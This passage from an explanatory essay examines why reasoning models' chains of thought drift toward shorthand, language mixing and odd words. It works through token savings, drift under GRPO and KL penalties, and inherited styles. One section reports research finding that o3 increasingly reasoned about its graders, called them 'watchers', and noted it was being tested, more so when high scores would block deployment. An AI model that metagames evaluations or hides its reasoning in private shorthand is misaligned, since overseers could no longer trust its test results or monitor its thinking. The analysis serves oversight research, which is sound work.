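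These results support the efficiency view only if something in training discourages long messages. They also suggest that useless symbols can survive that pressure if the useful ones depend on their position. A reasoning model resembles the ordinary listener in that its reward usually depends on an answer it gives after all the reasoning. But the comparison is loose, because the experiments used small recurrent networks that named isolated inputs in a code they had built from scratch, whereas a reasoning model starts with a human language and reads its own messages.

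### How a model could save tokens

The table lists the main savings open to a model that already writes English.

| Saving | Example | When it saves tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping articles and copulas (forms of "to be") | "the sum is even" becomes "sum even" | Nearly always, usually one token for each word dropped |
| Abbreviating | "without loss of generality" becomes "WLOG" | Only if the short form takes fewer tokens than the original |
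| Using symbols | "is greater than or equal to" becomes "≥" | Usually, especially for common symbols |
| Changing language | Reasoning in Chinese on an English question | Depends on the vocabulary of tokens and on how the model reasons in that language |
| Using one word for a phrase | "the case where both numbers are odd" becomes "oddcase" | Only after enough uses to repay any definition |

The first three savings need no new language, since people take notes this way and any mathematician would recognise "WLOG". Abbreviations don't always save tokens, because an unusual spelling can take more tokens than the full word, as some of DeepSeek's do. Only the last saving requires the model to give words meanings that a reader might not know.

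Researchers have measured the savings from changing language more directly than most other savings. Ahuja and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen models to reason in seven languages about math problems, with the question and final answer in English. They scored each language by how often at least one of four attempts was correct and in the requested language. The figures below are for R1, which nearly always used the requested language. They compare each language with English on the fairly easy MATH500 problems and the much harder AIME 2025 problems.

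| Language | Tokens saved, MATH500 | Tokens saved, AIME 2025 | Relative fall in score, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 37.8% | 47.8% | 24.7% |
| Spanish | 32.9% | 36.5% | 2.5% |
| Arabic | 27.0% | 37.2% | 13.6% |
| Russian | 37.0% | 13.3% | 4.9% |
| Chinese | 18.4% | 20.4% | 4.9% |
| Hindi | 17.8% | 25.8% | 18.5% |
| Turkish | 5.8% | 32.1% | 18.5% |

On MATH500, the token savings didn't change the score in any language. On AIME 2025, every other language scored lower than English, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that other languages preserve accuracy. Turkish also used 11% to 12% more tokens than English on two other sets of problems, and Hindi used almost 14% more on one of them.

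English evidently doesn't always require the fewest tokens for R1 to reason in. When Ahuja and colleagues had GPT-4o translate R1's non-English reasoning into English, it was still much shorter than the reasoning R1 had originally written in English. Most of the reduction therefore can't have come from packing more meaning into each token. R1 seems to have reasoned differently, perhaps with fewer repeated checks, rather than compressing the same reasoning. The comparison covers only problems that R1 solved in both languages, so it cannot show whether the omitted text would have helped on other problems.

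*Chinese Language Is Not More Efficient Than English in Vibe Coding* (2026), a preliminary study of programming tasks, found no general advantage for Chinese. The ratio of Chinese to English tokens depended on the model, and GLM-5 used only 2% fewer tokens in Chinese. Chinese needs fewer characters than English for most ideas, but a model's output is measured in tokens, and a single token may cover a whole English word. The study also notes that the cost of a task depends on how often the model succeeds, since a failed attempt may have to be repeated even if it used few tokens. This result does not contradict R1's figures, because the tasks differ too much from mathematics problems, but it shows that a language that looks compact on the page may save very few tokens.

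### When a private shorthand pays

Suppose that a phrase of four tokens occurs 50 times in a long chain of thought, for a total of 200 tokens. The model could instead spend 12 tokens defining a one-token name for it and then use the name 50 times, for a total of 62. This saves 138 tokens. In general, if a phrase of $k$ tokens occurs $n$ times and the model replaces it with a name of $m$ tokens after a definition of $d$ tokens, the saving is

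$$S = n(k - m) - d$$

Here each use saves three tokens, so the definition pays for itself after four uses.

With a length penalty of 0.001 per token, the saving adds 0.138 to the reward. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the shorthand raises the average reward only if it lowers accuracy by less than 13.8 percentage points. Accuracy could fall that far if the model sometimes failed to recover what the name stood for, but the margin is large.

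The price in this example is a steep one, however. At 0.001 per token, a chain of thought of 1,000 tokens costs as much as a correct answer earns. R1's English reasoning on AIME 2025 averaged about 8,000 tokens, and at this price the model would do better to guess at once. If a developer charged 0.0001 instead, the same shorthand would be worth only 0.0138, and a loss of 1.4 points of accuracy would cancel it. Long reasoning offers more chances to reuse a name, but it also requires a lower price for each token, so the case for shorthand does not simply get stronger as chains of thought get longer. (Under GRPO, the rescaling of rewards within each group also shifts the trade-off.)

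Anyone who reads the whole chain of thought can follow the shorthand as long as the model writes out the definition. If the same name proves useful on many problems, training could fix its meaning in the model's weights, and the model would no longer need the 12-token definition. Dropping it would raise the saving from 138 tokens to 150, but the text would no longer explain what the name means. A length penalty could therefore make the text harder to read, even if the shorthand began as sensible note-taking.

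Training can only reinforce a shorthand that the model has already tried. Dropping an article saves a token immediately, but introducing a new name takes 12 tokens before it saves any, and the model must then keep using the name consistently. If efficiency drives the changes, clipped grammar and familiar symbols should therefore appear well before private vocabulary. The model could also save tokens by writing less instead of using shorthand. Leaving out one needless 138-token check would save as much as the whole naming scheme, with no new word to remember.

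### What the view predicts

If the efficiency view is right, the changed text should use fewer tokens than ordinary English with the same content. A researcher can test this by rewriting a passage in ordinary English and counting both versions with the model's own tokeniser, including any definitions, since text that looks shorter may not use fewer tokens. The repeated words in o3's reasoning fit this view badly, because each repetition adds tokens and a length penalty should quickly remove unneeded words. A defender of the view would have to show that the repetitions carry information or shorten later reasoning by more than they add.

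The view also predicts that removing the new terms will hurt performance. 1a3orn expects it to fall "a great deal", since the answer depends on what the terms express. Deleting "oddcase" from a proof should damage the steps that rely on it, but replacing it with "the case where both numbers are odd" should only make the reasoning longer. If deleting a term did no harm, the model was probably not using it as the efficiency view claims. If accuracy fell even when the full phrase replaced the term, the term may have expressed more than the phrase does, or the model may have come to depend on its usual wording.

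## The view that word meanings drift for lack of anything to hold them

Unlike the efficiency view, the drift view doesn't require a new usage to save tokens in order to spread. If training rewards only the answer, a model can start using a word in a new sense without changing its reward, as long as it also reads the word in that sense. 1a3orn calls this natural drift and compares it to a random walk.

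### Many languages with the same reward

Call the chain of thought $c$ and the answer $a$. Suppose that $\sigma$ is a rule that exchanges some words for others, one for one, and that the model both writes and reads its reasoning by this rule. It reaches the same answers as before, and an outcome-based reward $r$ depends only on the answer, so

$$r(\sigma(c), a) = r(c, a)$$

A length penalty also makes no difference if the words that swap meanings each take one token. Ten words can be assigned to ten meanings in 10!, or 3,628,800, ways, and only one of these matches English usage.

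Noise in training can push a model from one such language toward another. Suppose a model is equally likely to call the program that checks its work "the grader" or "the watchers", and that four of its 16 attempts at a problem succeed. The chance that all four successes use "watchers" is one in 16. If they do, GRPO gives each of them an advantage of about +1.73. If six of the 12 failures also use "watchers", at about −0.58 each, the advantages sum to about +3.5 for "watchers" and −3.5 for "grader", although the choice of word had no effect on whether the attempts succeeded. Training on the next problem may reverse the change or add to it.

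In a simple random walk, the typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps. Over the 10,400 steps of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training, random noise would typically move a word's usage about 102 step-lengths from where it began. A steady pressure only a hundredth as strong as the noise would move it 104 step-lengths. Chance can therefore determine a model's vocabulary only where the alternatives are almost equally good. Some chance changes are hard to undo, however, because training can't reinforce a word that has become so improbable that the model never writes it.

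Some languages that score equally are easier to reach in training than others. The model learned in pretraining to read "watchers" as people who watch. If it suddenly wrote "banana" for "grader", it would misread its own text and get fewer answers right until it learned the new meaning. Word meanings should therefore drift through senses the model can already infer from context, as when "watchers" comes to include a scoring program.

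Training runs that differ only in their random seed could distinguish drift from efficiency. If word meanings drift by chance, each run should end with a different private vocabulary. A usage that saves tokens or helps the reasoning should appear in most runs.

### How firmly a KL penalty holds the text

A commenter on 1a3orn's post, emanuelr, thought natural drift was unlikely with current algorithms because they use a KL penalty, which discourages text that strays from the original model's. A change of wording with no benefit brings no reward to offset even a small penalty. The penalty acts like a spring, so random drift should level off at some distance from the start, and that distance is greater when the penalty is weaker.

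Suppose the reference model has a 1% probability of writing "watchers" at some point, and the trained model always writes it. In the simple form of the penalty, this use is penalized by $\beta \log 100$, or about $4.6\beta$. With DeepSeekMath's $\beta$ of 0.04, the penalty is 0.18, which is substantial if the reward for a correct answer is 1. With R1-Zero's $\beta$ of 0.001, it is less than 0.005.

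As emanuelr acknowledged, developers may also replace the reference model during training, so that drift is then measured from a newer model. DeepSeek did this every 400 steps. If the probability of "watchers" doubled in each such period, it could go from 1% to 64% in 2,400 steps. The probability would never be more than double that under the current reference model, and the penalty would be about 0.0007 per use.

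The penalty constrains meaning even less, because it compares only the probabilities of words given the text so far. "The watchers may run tests" is ordinary English whether the watchers are people or a scoring script, so the new sense may add nothing to the penalty. Repetition also reduces the penalty for an odd word, because once "watchers" has appeared several times in a chain of thought, the reference model assigns it a higher probability.

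### Islands, notebooks and bargaining programs

1a3orn points out that if a group of people spent four centuries on a small island without outside contact, their language would probably change, but not necessarily in ways that suited the island better. Personal notes are a closer parallel to chain-of-thought text in one respect, because the writer is also the reader and can use words in a private sense without being misunderstood. But notes also change because short forms save effort, which is the explanation the efficiency view gives. 1a3orn reports thinking almost entirely in terms that other people would understand, and usually takes private terms as a sign of unclear and probably mistaken thinking.

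Drift under reinforcement learning predates reasoning models. In 2017, researchers at Facebook built programs that bargained over books, hats and balls. The programs learned from human negotiations and then practised against each other, with a reward for a good deal. When training updated both sides at once, their messages diverged from human language, so the researchers kept one side fixed.

Two years later, Lee, Cho and Kiela studied the problem in a translation game. One program translated French into English, a second translated that English into German, and the reward depended on the outcome. The intermediate English could drift badly even though the programs had started with real English. The best remedy combined a penalty for improbable English with a task that linked the English to images. Making the text look like English evidently did not ensure that it carried the intended meaning,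 and a KL penalty has the same weakness.

These cases show that drift can happen when the reward doesn't depend on the wording. They give a rough idea of how fast it happens in a large reasoning model, which is trained on far more human text and communicates only with itself.

### How o3's words changed during training

The most direct evidence on reasoning models comes from *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI. They examined successive checkpoints (saved versions) of o3 from a stretch of reinforcement learning meant to improve its capabilities. This stretch came before any safety training, so safety training can't have caused the changes they found.

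They studied "metagaming", meaning reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the story of a task. They concentrated on five tests of alignment. In one, the model fills in a private survey about upgrades and must then give a copy to a safety board, which will deny the upgrades if the answers look too power-seeking. In another, it records values above a permitted limit and may have an incentive to falsify the log. The others involve deliberate underperformance, an impossible coding task and a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

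For each checkpoint, Schoen and Nitishinskaya measured how often "reward", "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" referred to something outside the story. The model rarely used these words early in training. Later it used them more often, and a larger proportion of the uses referred to something outside the story, apparently whatever was checking or scoring the model. Finding the terms took extensive manual review, since "scoreboard" looks normal in a sentence about scores and is harder to spot than a loop such as "disclaim disclaim".

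"Redwood" had an even looser sense. Redwood Research is an AI safety organisation, and METR had noticed GPT-5 wrongly naming it as the source of an evaluation. Schoen and Nitishinskaya doubt that this is always a simple mistake, because the model seems to apply the name to nearly anything connected with AI safety or evaluation. Across the five tests, it wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI", mostly in connection with deception, evaluation or alignment. Some uses came up when the model referred to "similar tasks" that it may have made up.

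Checkpoints can show how word use changed over time, which a single transcript can't, but the model's subject matter was changing too. During this training, the share of attempts at alignment tests in which o3 wrote that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. A model that writes about graders more often will also use "scoreboard" for a grader more often, even if its chance of using that word for any given mention of a grader hasn't changed. To isolate a change of meaning, a researcher could take passages about a grader from each checkpoint and count the words used for it. The researcher could also give early and late checkpoints the same ambiguous sentence and compare how they continue it.

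The increase in metagaming doesn't look random either. In the test of deliberate underperformance, o3 was told that a score above a certain threshold would block its deployment. Under that rule, it talked more about being evaluated as training went on, but it did not when a score below the threshold would block deployment. In the log test, metagaming rose although the reasoning stayed about the same length. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suspect that thinking about the grader is broadly useful for earning reward. Training may therefore have favoured the concept because it was useful, while the name arose by chance, since calling a grader an "aggregator" has no obvious advantage.

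Word counts provide a second kind of evidence. In a September 2025 paper, Schoen and colleagues compared word frequencies in o3's reasoning with those in general web text to find extreme outliers. The post on OpenAI's research blog also cites this method. According to figures reproduced by 1a3orn, "marinade" was 8,344 times as frequent as in ordinary text when o3 worked on science questions, and 6,943 times as frequent in alignment tests. These ratios are easy to misread because the word is rare in ordinary text. If a word made up one in ten million words of web text, a ratio of 8,344 would mean about one use in every 1,200 words.

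"Marinade" was no more common in the alignment tests, and neither setting has much to do with cooking, so the word's usual meaning can't explain why it appeared so often. The counts can't show whether it had gained a new meaning or lost its meaning, and only a new meaning would be semantic drift. "Watchers" and "scoreboard" are therefore better evidence for this view, although they are much less striking.

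### The cost of enforcing a human language

1a3orn proposes testing the drift view by penalising the new language and checking whether the model gets worse at its tasks. If the new language is no better than a human one, as the drift view implies, performance should not fall. As far as 1a3orn knew, it did fall somewhat, so drift was probably not a complete explanation.

The performance loss reported in *DeepSeek-R1* comes from an experiment on a distilled model with 7 billion parameters, not on R1 itself. Without the language reward, the model increasingly mixed languages as training went on, but with the reward it stayed consistent throughout. Its mathematics scores were comparable either way, and its coding scores were slightly lower with the reward. A small loss on one of two benchmarks is weak evidence that mixing languages improves reasoning.

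The loss has other possible explanations. When every attempt at a problem was correct, the language reward could be the only source of difference in their total rewards, just as a length penalty can be. Updates driven only by the language reward might slightly disturb skills that coding depends on, even if the model lost no useful language.

The reward may also have removed shorthand that people use themselves. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Chinese sentence in which QwQ-32B-Preview used the English word "undefined" for a division by zero. The word takes one token, while either Chinese alternative takes two and is more ambiguous. The model also wrote "Pythagorean identity" in English within Chinese reasoning, as a bilingual mathematician might. DeepSeek's formula counts such words as departures from Chinese. Removing them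 could do some harm even if everything else in the mixed text was drift.

More importantly, DeepSeek's reward doesn't discourage private meanings. "Watchers" counts as an English word whatever the model uses it to mean. The experiment therefore tests one explanation of language mixing but provides almost no evidence about the changes in o3. A closer test would train two copies of a model and penalise one of them for using words in ways that a reader could not understand from their ordinary meanings. If drift alone explains the changes, both copies should end up equally accurate.

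### Whether language mixing is drift

Li and colleagues later measured how often Chinese–English models switched language at different stages of training, using the 500 mathematics problems of MATH500. With Chinese prompts, Qwen2.5-32B switched on 14.8% of problems after pretraining and on 8.8% after fine-tuning and training on human preferences. The reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview switched on 77.4% of problems with Chinese prompts but on only 0.6% with English prompts. R1-Zero mixed languages less often than R1 in these tests, contrary to DeepSeek's account, possibly because Li and colleagues always took the model's most probable token.

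They also tracked a 1.5-billion-parameter model through training with GRPO. The scores below are average rewards on a set of English problems.

| Training step | Responses that mix languages | Score of mixed responses | Score of single-language responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 0.438 | 0.281 |
| 400 | 65.6% | 0.524 | 0.386 |
| 600 | 57.8% | 0.662 | 0.407 |
| 800 | 73.4% | 0.681 | 0.441 |
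| 1,200 | 85.9% | 0.555 | 0.611 |
| 1,800 | 100% | 0.688 | None left |
| 2,400 | 100% | 0.688 | None left |

Li and colleagues conclude that mixed responses consistently did better and that GRPO therefore reinforced them. Mixed responses scored higher up to step 800, which is hard to explain as a pure random walk. At step 1,200 single-language responses scored slightly higher, yet mixed responses later replaced them completely. That last change could be drift, but the step 1,200 comparison may rest on only nine single-language responses, since the percentages fit a sample of 64. A higher score also doesn't prove that mixing caused the success.

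Li and colleagues tested cause and effect by blocking one language while QwQ-32B-Preview was writing. On Chinese prompts, forcing the model to reason only in Chinese lowered its accuracy on MATH500 by 5.6 percentage points but raised it on 118 fill-in-the-blank problems from China's college entrance examination. They acknowledge that blocking tokens may itself do some harm. They tested only mathematics, and mainly one model.

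The drop in performance on MATH500 doesn't rule out drift, because a model that has come to rely on certain words will do worse when it suddenly can't write them, even if those words were never better than the alternatives. Only a restriction that applies throughout training, as in DeepSeek's experiment, gives the model time to adapt.

Other results show that language restrictions do not always lower accuracy. Wang, Lange and Adel (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, studied 15 languages and found that forcing models to reason in Latin or Chinese script notably improved accuracy. In *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, Lin and Jurgens (2026) analysed about 7,000 chains of thought from 15 models. How often a model switched languages had no significant effect on accuracy. Switches to words with the right meaning were associated with correct answers, but smoother and more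 natural switching was associated with wrong ones. Deliberate mixing can also help. In *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025), models learned to reason in English while keeping names, quotations and key terms in Korean, and this usually beat reasoning in either language alone.

A stronger objection to treating language mixing as a random walk is that the changes have a consistent direction. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) describes a model whose reasoning moved toward the dominant language of its pretraining as it trained with GRPO on school arithmetic in Ukrainian. In *Beyond English-Centric Training* (2025), models that trained on Chinese or German problems without a language constraint ended up with 0% consistency in the training language, and enforcing consistency impaired their reasoning across languages. Lin and Jurgens found that Arabic,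 Hindi and Thai prompts often led to mostly Chinese reasoning, while most other languages led to English. A random walk should not keep leading to the same two languages. Mixing looks more like a return to the languages in which a model reasons best, or at least those it has been trained on most.

A language reward can also fail to keep a model's reasoning in the target language, which makes it harder to measure how much accuracy is lost by reasoning in one language. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) examines a system with two rewards. One checks only whether the response as a whole passes a language detector, and the other is based on a stronger model's judgment of how well the reasoning aligns across languages. The trained model often included just enough of the target language to pass the detector and did much of its reasoning in Chinese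 and English, so its accuracy would reveal little about the effect of using a single language.

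## The view that the text imitates human shorthand and keeps its starting style

1a3orn and nostalgebraist, another writer on LessWrong, think that reinforcement learning mostly selects among styles the model has already learned, whereas the efficiency and drift views both expect it to move the model's text away from human language. On this view, reasoning becomes clipped because people's own notes are clipped, and the final style depends heavily on the starting style. nostalgebraist doubts that the need to solve hard problems constrains legibility much at current levels of ability, so details of the starting model and the training setup could make the text more or less legible.

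1a3orn also argues from human experience that people rarely invent a language to solve a problem that isn't about language. Lojban, a language constructed to be less ambiguous than natural ones, has not featured in important scientific discoveries. People do invent notation, as they did for calculus, but it is a small addition to a language they already use. Commenters replied that mathematical and programming languages are useful inventions of this kind. They also argued that a new language is hard work for a person but may be easy for a model, because training constantly adjusts how the model represents every token. The analogy is weak evidence for either side, and the way training works provides better evidence.

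### Selection among existing styles

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce text that the model produces. If a model has probability $p$ of using some style in one attempt, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts uses it is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model that writes clipped notes in 5% of its attempts has a 56% chance of writing them at least once in a group of 16. If it used an invented language in one attempt in a billion, the chance of that language appearing in the group would be about one in 60 million.

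Some training methods restrict the model's choice of words further. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek's report on a later model, describes using top-p sampling, which considers only the most probable tokens, up to a set share of the total probability. If that share is 95% and more probable words already cover it, the model can't pick a word with a probability of 1%, so training can't reward that word. DeepSeek found that applying the same restriction when updating the model helped keep its language consistent.

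Research on problem solving also gives this view some support. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) summarises results on pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. Models do better after reinforcement learning when they get only a few attempts, but their base models often catch up when $k$ is large. By the formula above, a solution with a 1% chance per attempt appears at least once in 256 attempts 92% of the time. Training may therefore have made an existing solution more probable instead of creating a new one. However, these results are about solutions, and a model's wording could change even if its solutions don't.

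Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) examined style more directly in *Echo Chamber*. They pretrained small models from scratch on mathematical text that included solutions in up to three recognisable formats, two using code and one using ordinary language. They then trained the models on school mathematics problems, with a reward based only on the answer. The models quickly settled on one format and nearly stopped using the others. A model that had seen only one of the code formats went from mixing two kinds of quotation mark to using one, a change very unlikely to have affected its answers.

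The format a model settled on was usually the most accurate, but not always. One model started with 62% of its solutions in one code format and 28% in the other, and ended up using the second almost exclusively. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of the first format in pretraining, the model started with similar proportions but settled on the first format. That format was less accurate, and overall accuracy fell. Outcome rewards can evidently entrench a style from pretraining, even a less accurate one. But the largest of these models had only 1 billion parameters, and they trained only briefly on easy problems, so they had little opportunity to invent anything.

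Selection can leave a model with more than one style. In the *Select and Improve* (2026) experiments, reinforcement learning could lead a model to use different strategies for different problems, all drawn from the pretraining data. A reasoning model might likewise write terse notes for a logic puzzle and full sentences for a history question.

### The shorthand of DeepSeek V3.2

DeepSeek trained V3.2 with a length penalty, so the efficiency view predicts that its reasoning will save tokens. In 2026, 1a3orn tested this by giving the model puzzles in which it had to work out the order of several events named after animals. Such puzzles are easy to generate in any number, and the model has almost certainly not seen a particular one before. But they need only a narrow kind of reasoning, so the results may not apply to other tasks.

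Early in a chain of thought, V3.2 wrote mostly complete sentences, with an occasional missing verb. Later it dropped more verbs and left out spaces. 1a3orn measured a fall in the share of words that were forms of "to be" as the text went on, and a rise in the share of punctuation marks without a space after them, as in "1,2,3,4" instead of "1, 2, 3, 4". The fall in forms of "to be" appeared at every sampling temperature (a setting for how random the choice of tokens is) that 1a3orn tried.

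In one case the model also gave the animals shorter names. 1a3orn ran these names through a tokeniser, which divides text into tokens, and found that they saved no tokens.

| Full text | Tokens | Shortened text | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | Dg | 2 |
| Fish | 1 | Fs | 2 |
| Cat | 1 | Ct | 1 |
| Bird | 1 | Bd | 1 |
| A later passage with the words written out | 89 | The same passage as the model wrote it | 92 |

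An optimised code would not contain "Dg", because each use takes one more token than "Dog" and so slightly lowers the reward. "Ct" takes as many tokens as "Cat", so using it never makes up for the tokens needed to introduce it. Both abbreviations save a letter when a person writes by hand. The shorthand is better suited to saving handwriting than to saving tokens, as one would expect if the model learned it from human notes.

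However, the 89-token version restores only the shortened words and keeps the clipped grammar, and dropping a verb usually does save a token. The length penalty may have favoured notes because they are shorter than full sentences, even with a few wasteful abbreviations. Training would have put little pressure on the model to drop those abbreviations. At a penalty of 0.0001 per token, the three extra tokens reduce the reward by 0.0003, and the version of GRPO in *DeepSeek-V3.2* doesn't magnify small differences because it doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The counts are therefore good evidence against a finely tuned code but weak evidence against a general pressure for brevity.

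The change within a single chain of thought is also hard to attribute to the length penalty alone. The model's weights stay fixed while it writes, and the penalty counts early and late tokens equally. People's notes often get terser as they go, and a language model tends to continue in the style of the preceding text, so dropping one verb makes it more likely to drop another. On the efficiency view, later sentences could need fewer words because the context is already there. DeepSeek trained a variant, V3.2-Speciale, with a reduced length penalty. If the penalty causes the clipped style, Speciale should write fuller sentences at the same point in its reasoning, although its different training data could also affect its style.

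V3.2 occasionally put Chinese into English reasoning, despite a reward for consistent language. In one example it wrote 至少 ("at least"), which made sense in context. 1a3orn found a better clue to the source of such text in spelling mistakes. One chain of thought contained the meaningless phrase 也不知到 where 也不知道, roughly "also don't know", would have fit. The final characters, 到 and 道, are both pronounced *dào*. Most people type Chinese by spelling out the sound in Latin letters and choosing from a list of characters, so they can easily pick the wrong one.

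The model presumably learned to swap Chinese characters that sound alike from people who typed in a hurry, or from other text that copied them, since it doesn't type on a keyboard itself. If its text had evolved into a code to save tokens, there would be no particular reason for these swaps. The misspelling indicates where the characters came from but doesn't explain why the model switched to Chinese, and 1a3orn saw only a few such cases.

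### How one model passes its style to another

*DeepSeek-R1* describes a deliberate change in starting style. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, while R1 more often writes "I". For R1's cold-start examples, human annotators rewrote reasoning in a conversational style, and a language model then rewrote more of it in the same way. DeepSeek attributes R1's vivid manner mainly to its own engineering. Later reinforcement learning did not restore "we", which fits the view that the text keeps its starting style, although a second round of fine-tuning could also have reinforced "I".

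Oddities can spread unintentionally in the same way. A model that learns by imitation does best on its training objective when its probabilities match the frequencies in the examples. Suppose a company uses an older model's chains of thought for midtraining, and a stray word makes up one in every 1,000 tokens. The new model will learn to write it about that often in similar contexts. Keeping only chains of thought with correct answers won't remove the word if it is equally common in correct and incorrect ones. A KL penalty in the next stage may even help preserve the word, because the reference model uses it too.

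V3.2 went through a process of this kind. DeepSeek first trained separate specialists in six areas, including mathematics and programming, with large amounts of reinforcement learning. The specialists then wrote training data for the final model, which went on to thousands of steps of its own reinforcement learning. Any shorthand the mathematics specialist had picked up could therefore reach the final model as an example to copy. This also makes V3.2 a difficult test case. Its starting style already contains the effects of earlier reinforcement learning, so text that looks inherited may have begun as a response to a reward.

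1a3orn suspects that OpenAI's models inherited their odd words in this way, and guesses that OpenAI started the GPT-5 series from o3's reasoning to save time. METR's excerpts from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max contain o3 words such as "marinade" and "illusions". If 1a3orn is right, these models are not independent evidence that reinforcement learning produces such words. OpenAI has not confirmed the guess, and the shared words may instead come from a shared base model.

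A commenter asked why OpenAI wouldn't have filtered out the illegible examples. Nearly all of o3's transcripts may have contained some odd language, so filtering would have left too few clean ones. Inheritance also can't easily explain a sudden increase. Apollo Research found non-Latin script in 0.55% of GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning tokens, about 34 times the 0.016% it found for GPT-5, so something in the later model's training must have introduced or amplified it.

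Fine-tuning on readable reasoning from older models could also keep a new model's reasoning readable. nostalgebraist understood from Anthropic that it had stopped training directly on the chain of thought with Claude 4.5, but had still fine-tuned the newer models on reasoning from older ones. If reinforcement learning always made unscored text illegible, the newer models' reasoning should have become harder to read, but nostalgebraist saw no sign of this. Imitating readable examples might have "inoculated" them. That argument is weaker now, because Anthropic accidentally scored the chains of thought of some of the newer models. nostalgebraist replies that a grader with no instructions about the reasoning may do little for its legibility, but the newer Claude models still don't provide a clean test.

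### Room for denser English

1a3orn doubts that models need a new language to reason more densely, even if length penalties do push them to do so. A good essay by George Orwell or Benoit Mandelbrot contains far more information per sentence than most human writing or most chains of thought, and people can still read it. 1a3orn expects chains of thought to become denser as models improve, and thinks ordinary language may handle the added density surprisingly well.

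*Shorthand for Thought* (Zhao, Land and colleagues, 2026) divides reasoning tokens into predictable ones, which form recurring phrases that organise the reasoning, and less predictable ones, which carry the content of the problem. This suggests that some of the savings could come from shortening many of the recurring phrases, which a model could do without giving any word a private meaning. These phrases aren't necessarily dispensable, though, since one such as "let me check that" may start a useful check.

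Training also won't necessarily produce readable dense English, even though it exists. Orwell wrote for other people, whereas outcome-based training doesn't reward a dense English sentence more than an equally short and useful private abbreviation. The model's existing habits favour the English sentence, but how long those habits will last is disputed.

### Objections to the imitation view

The token counts come from one model, four animal names and one passage. 1a3orn has also read hundreds of chains of thought from open-weight models and reports that their shorthand always looked human, but this is only an impression. A better test would repeat the token counts on random passages from several models.

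Imitation may also be only the first stage. Any model starts from what it learned in pretraining, so early shorthand should look human even if longer training would eventually replace it. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree on whether such training mainly brings out existing abilities or produces new kinds of behaviour. *DeepSeek-R1* argues that R1-Zero could explore ways of reasoning that human examples would have discouraged. Comparing checkpoints could help settle the matter, because wasteful forms such as "Dg" should disappear over time and useful ones remain if the model is tuning its shorthand to the length penalty, whereas both should persist if it is only imitating people.

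o3 is a harder case for this view, since nobody takes notes that read "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". 1a3orn treats such text as a separate problem with several possible causes, and expects both commercial pressure and well-designed training to reduce it as long as it works less well than English. 1a3orn also accepts that a model might give a word such as "watchers" a more specialised meaning, but regards this as jargon and not a new language. Schoen objects that nobody is claiming that models invent a language from nothing. Drifting meanings are enough to mislead a reader, and the checkpoints of o3 suggest that some meanings did change.

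Text can also be unreadable even when it is still in English. Schoen compares o3's reasoning before safety training to notes typed on a phone, in a shorthand that developed over time and that probably nobody else could follow. A note such as "same as B but flip, then check 3" contains only ordinary words, but a reader can't use it without knowing what "B" and "3" refer to. Evidence that a model learned its shorthand from people therefore gives limited reassurance to anyone who has to monitor it, though they might recover the meaning from earlier text if the model wrote the missing details there.

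## The view that strange tokens are by-products of training

A loop such as "disclaim disclaim" may have no function, and neither imitation nor efficiency explains it well. On the spandrel view, training reinforced the loop only because it happened to accompany successful reasoning. 1a3orn compares this to an athlete who wins some important games in red socks and then wears them to every important game. The athlete can ask whether socks could affect the result, but outcome-based training has no such check and reinforces whatever the model wrote in a successful attempt.

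### How chance can reinforce a useless word

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and four succeed. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so GRPO gives each success an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. In four of the attempts, the model needlessly repeats a word. By chance, three of those attempts succeed and one fails. Their advantages sum to 3 − 1 = +2, so the model becomes slightly more likely to repeat words needlessly.

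Such a result is common. If stumbling has no effect on success, the four stumbles fall at random among the eight attempts:

| Stumbling attempts that succeed | Chance | Net push on the stumble |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.4% | +4 |
| 3 | 22.9% | +2 |
| 2 | 51.4% | 0 |
| 1 | 22.9% | −2 |
| 0 | 1.4% | −4 |

Nearly a quarter of such groups encourage the stumble, but just as many discourage it, so the average push is zero.

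In 1a3orn's version, the stumble comes right after some good reasoning, and training ties the two together. This seems to avoid the cancellation, because good reasoning usually leads to success. However, training also reinforces the attempts in which the model reasoned well and did not stumble. Suppose that after good reasoning the model stumbles with probability $p$, and that the attempt has the same advantage $a$ either way. The update moves the model's score for the stumble, from which it computes the probability, by $a(1-p)$ if it stumbled and by $-ap$ if it did not. On average the change is

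$$p \cdot a(1-p) - (1-p) \cdot ap = 0$$

With $p$ at 1% and $a$ at +1, one attempt in 100 pushes the score up by 0.99 and the other 99 push it down by 0.01 each. As good reasoning becomes more common, so do stumbles, but the chance of a stumble after good reasoning stays at 1%.

*Restoring Exploration after Post-Training* (2026) argues that GRPO has a similar uneven effect on word choice in general. The model quickly settles on one option at the branching points that decide whether the answer is right, while its other choices stay varied for longer. This is roughly what one would expect if training didn't consistently push the unimportant choices in any direction. For a strange token to last as a by-product of training, something must therefore favor it over the alternatives.

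### Noise from rare accidents

The pushes cancel only on average, and a training run may not contain enough samples for them to cancel. In the example above, 99 ordinary continuations are needed to offset one reinforced stumble. A group of eight attempts usually contains no stumble at that point, but occasionally it contains one with a very large push. Long chains of thought also rarely reach the same point twice, so a stumble in one context has to be offset by what the model learns in others.

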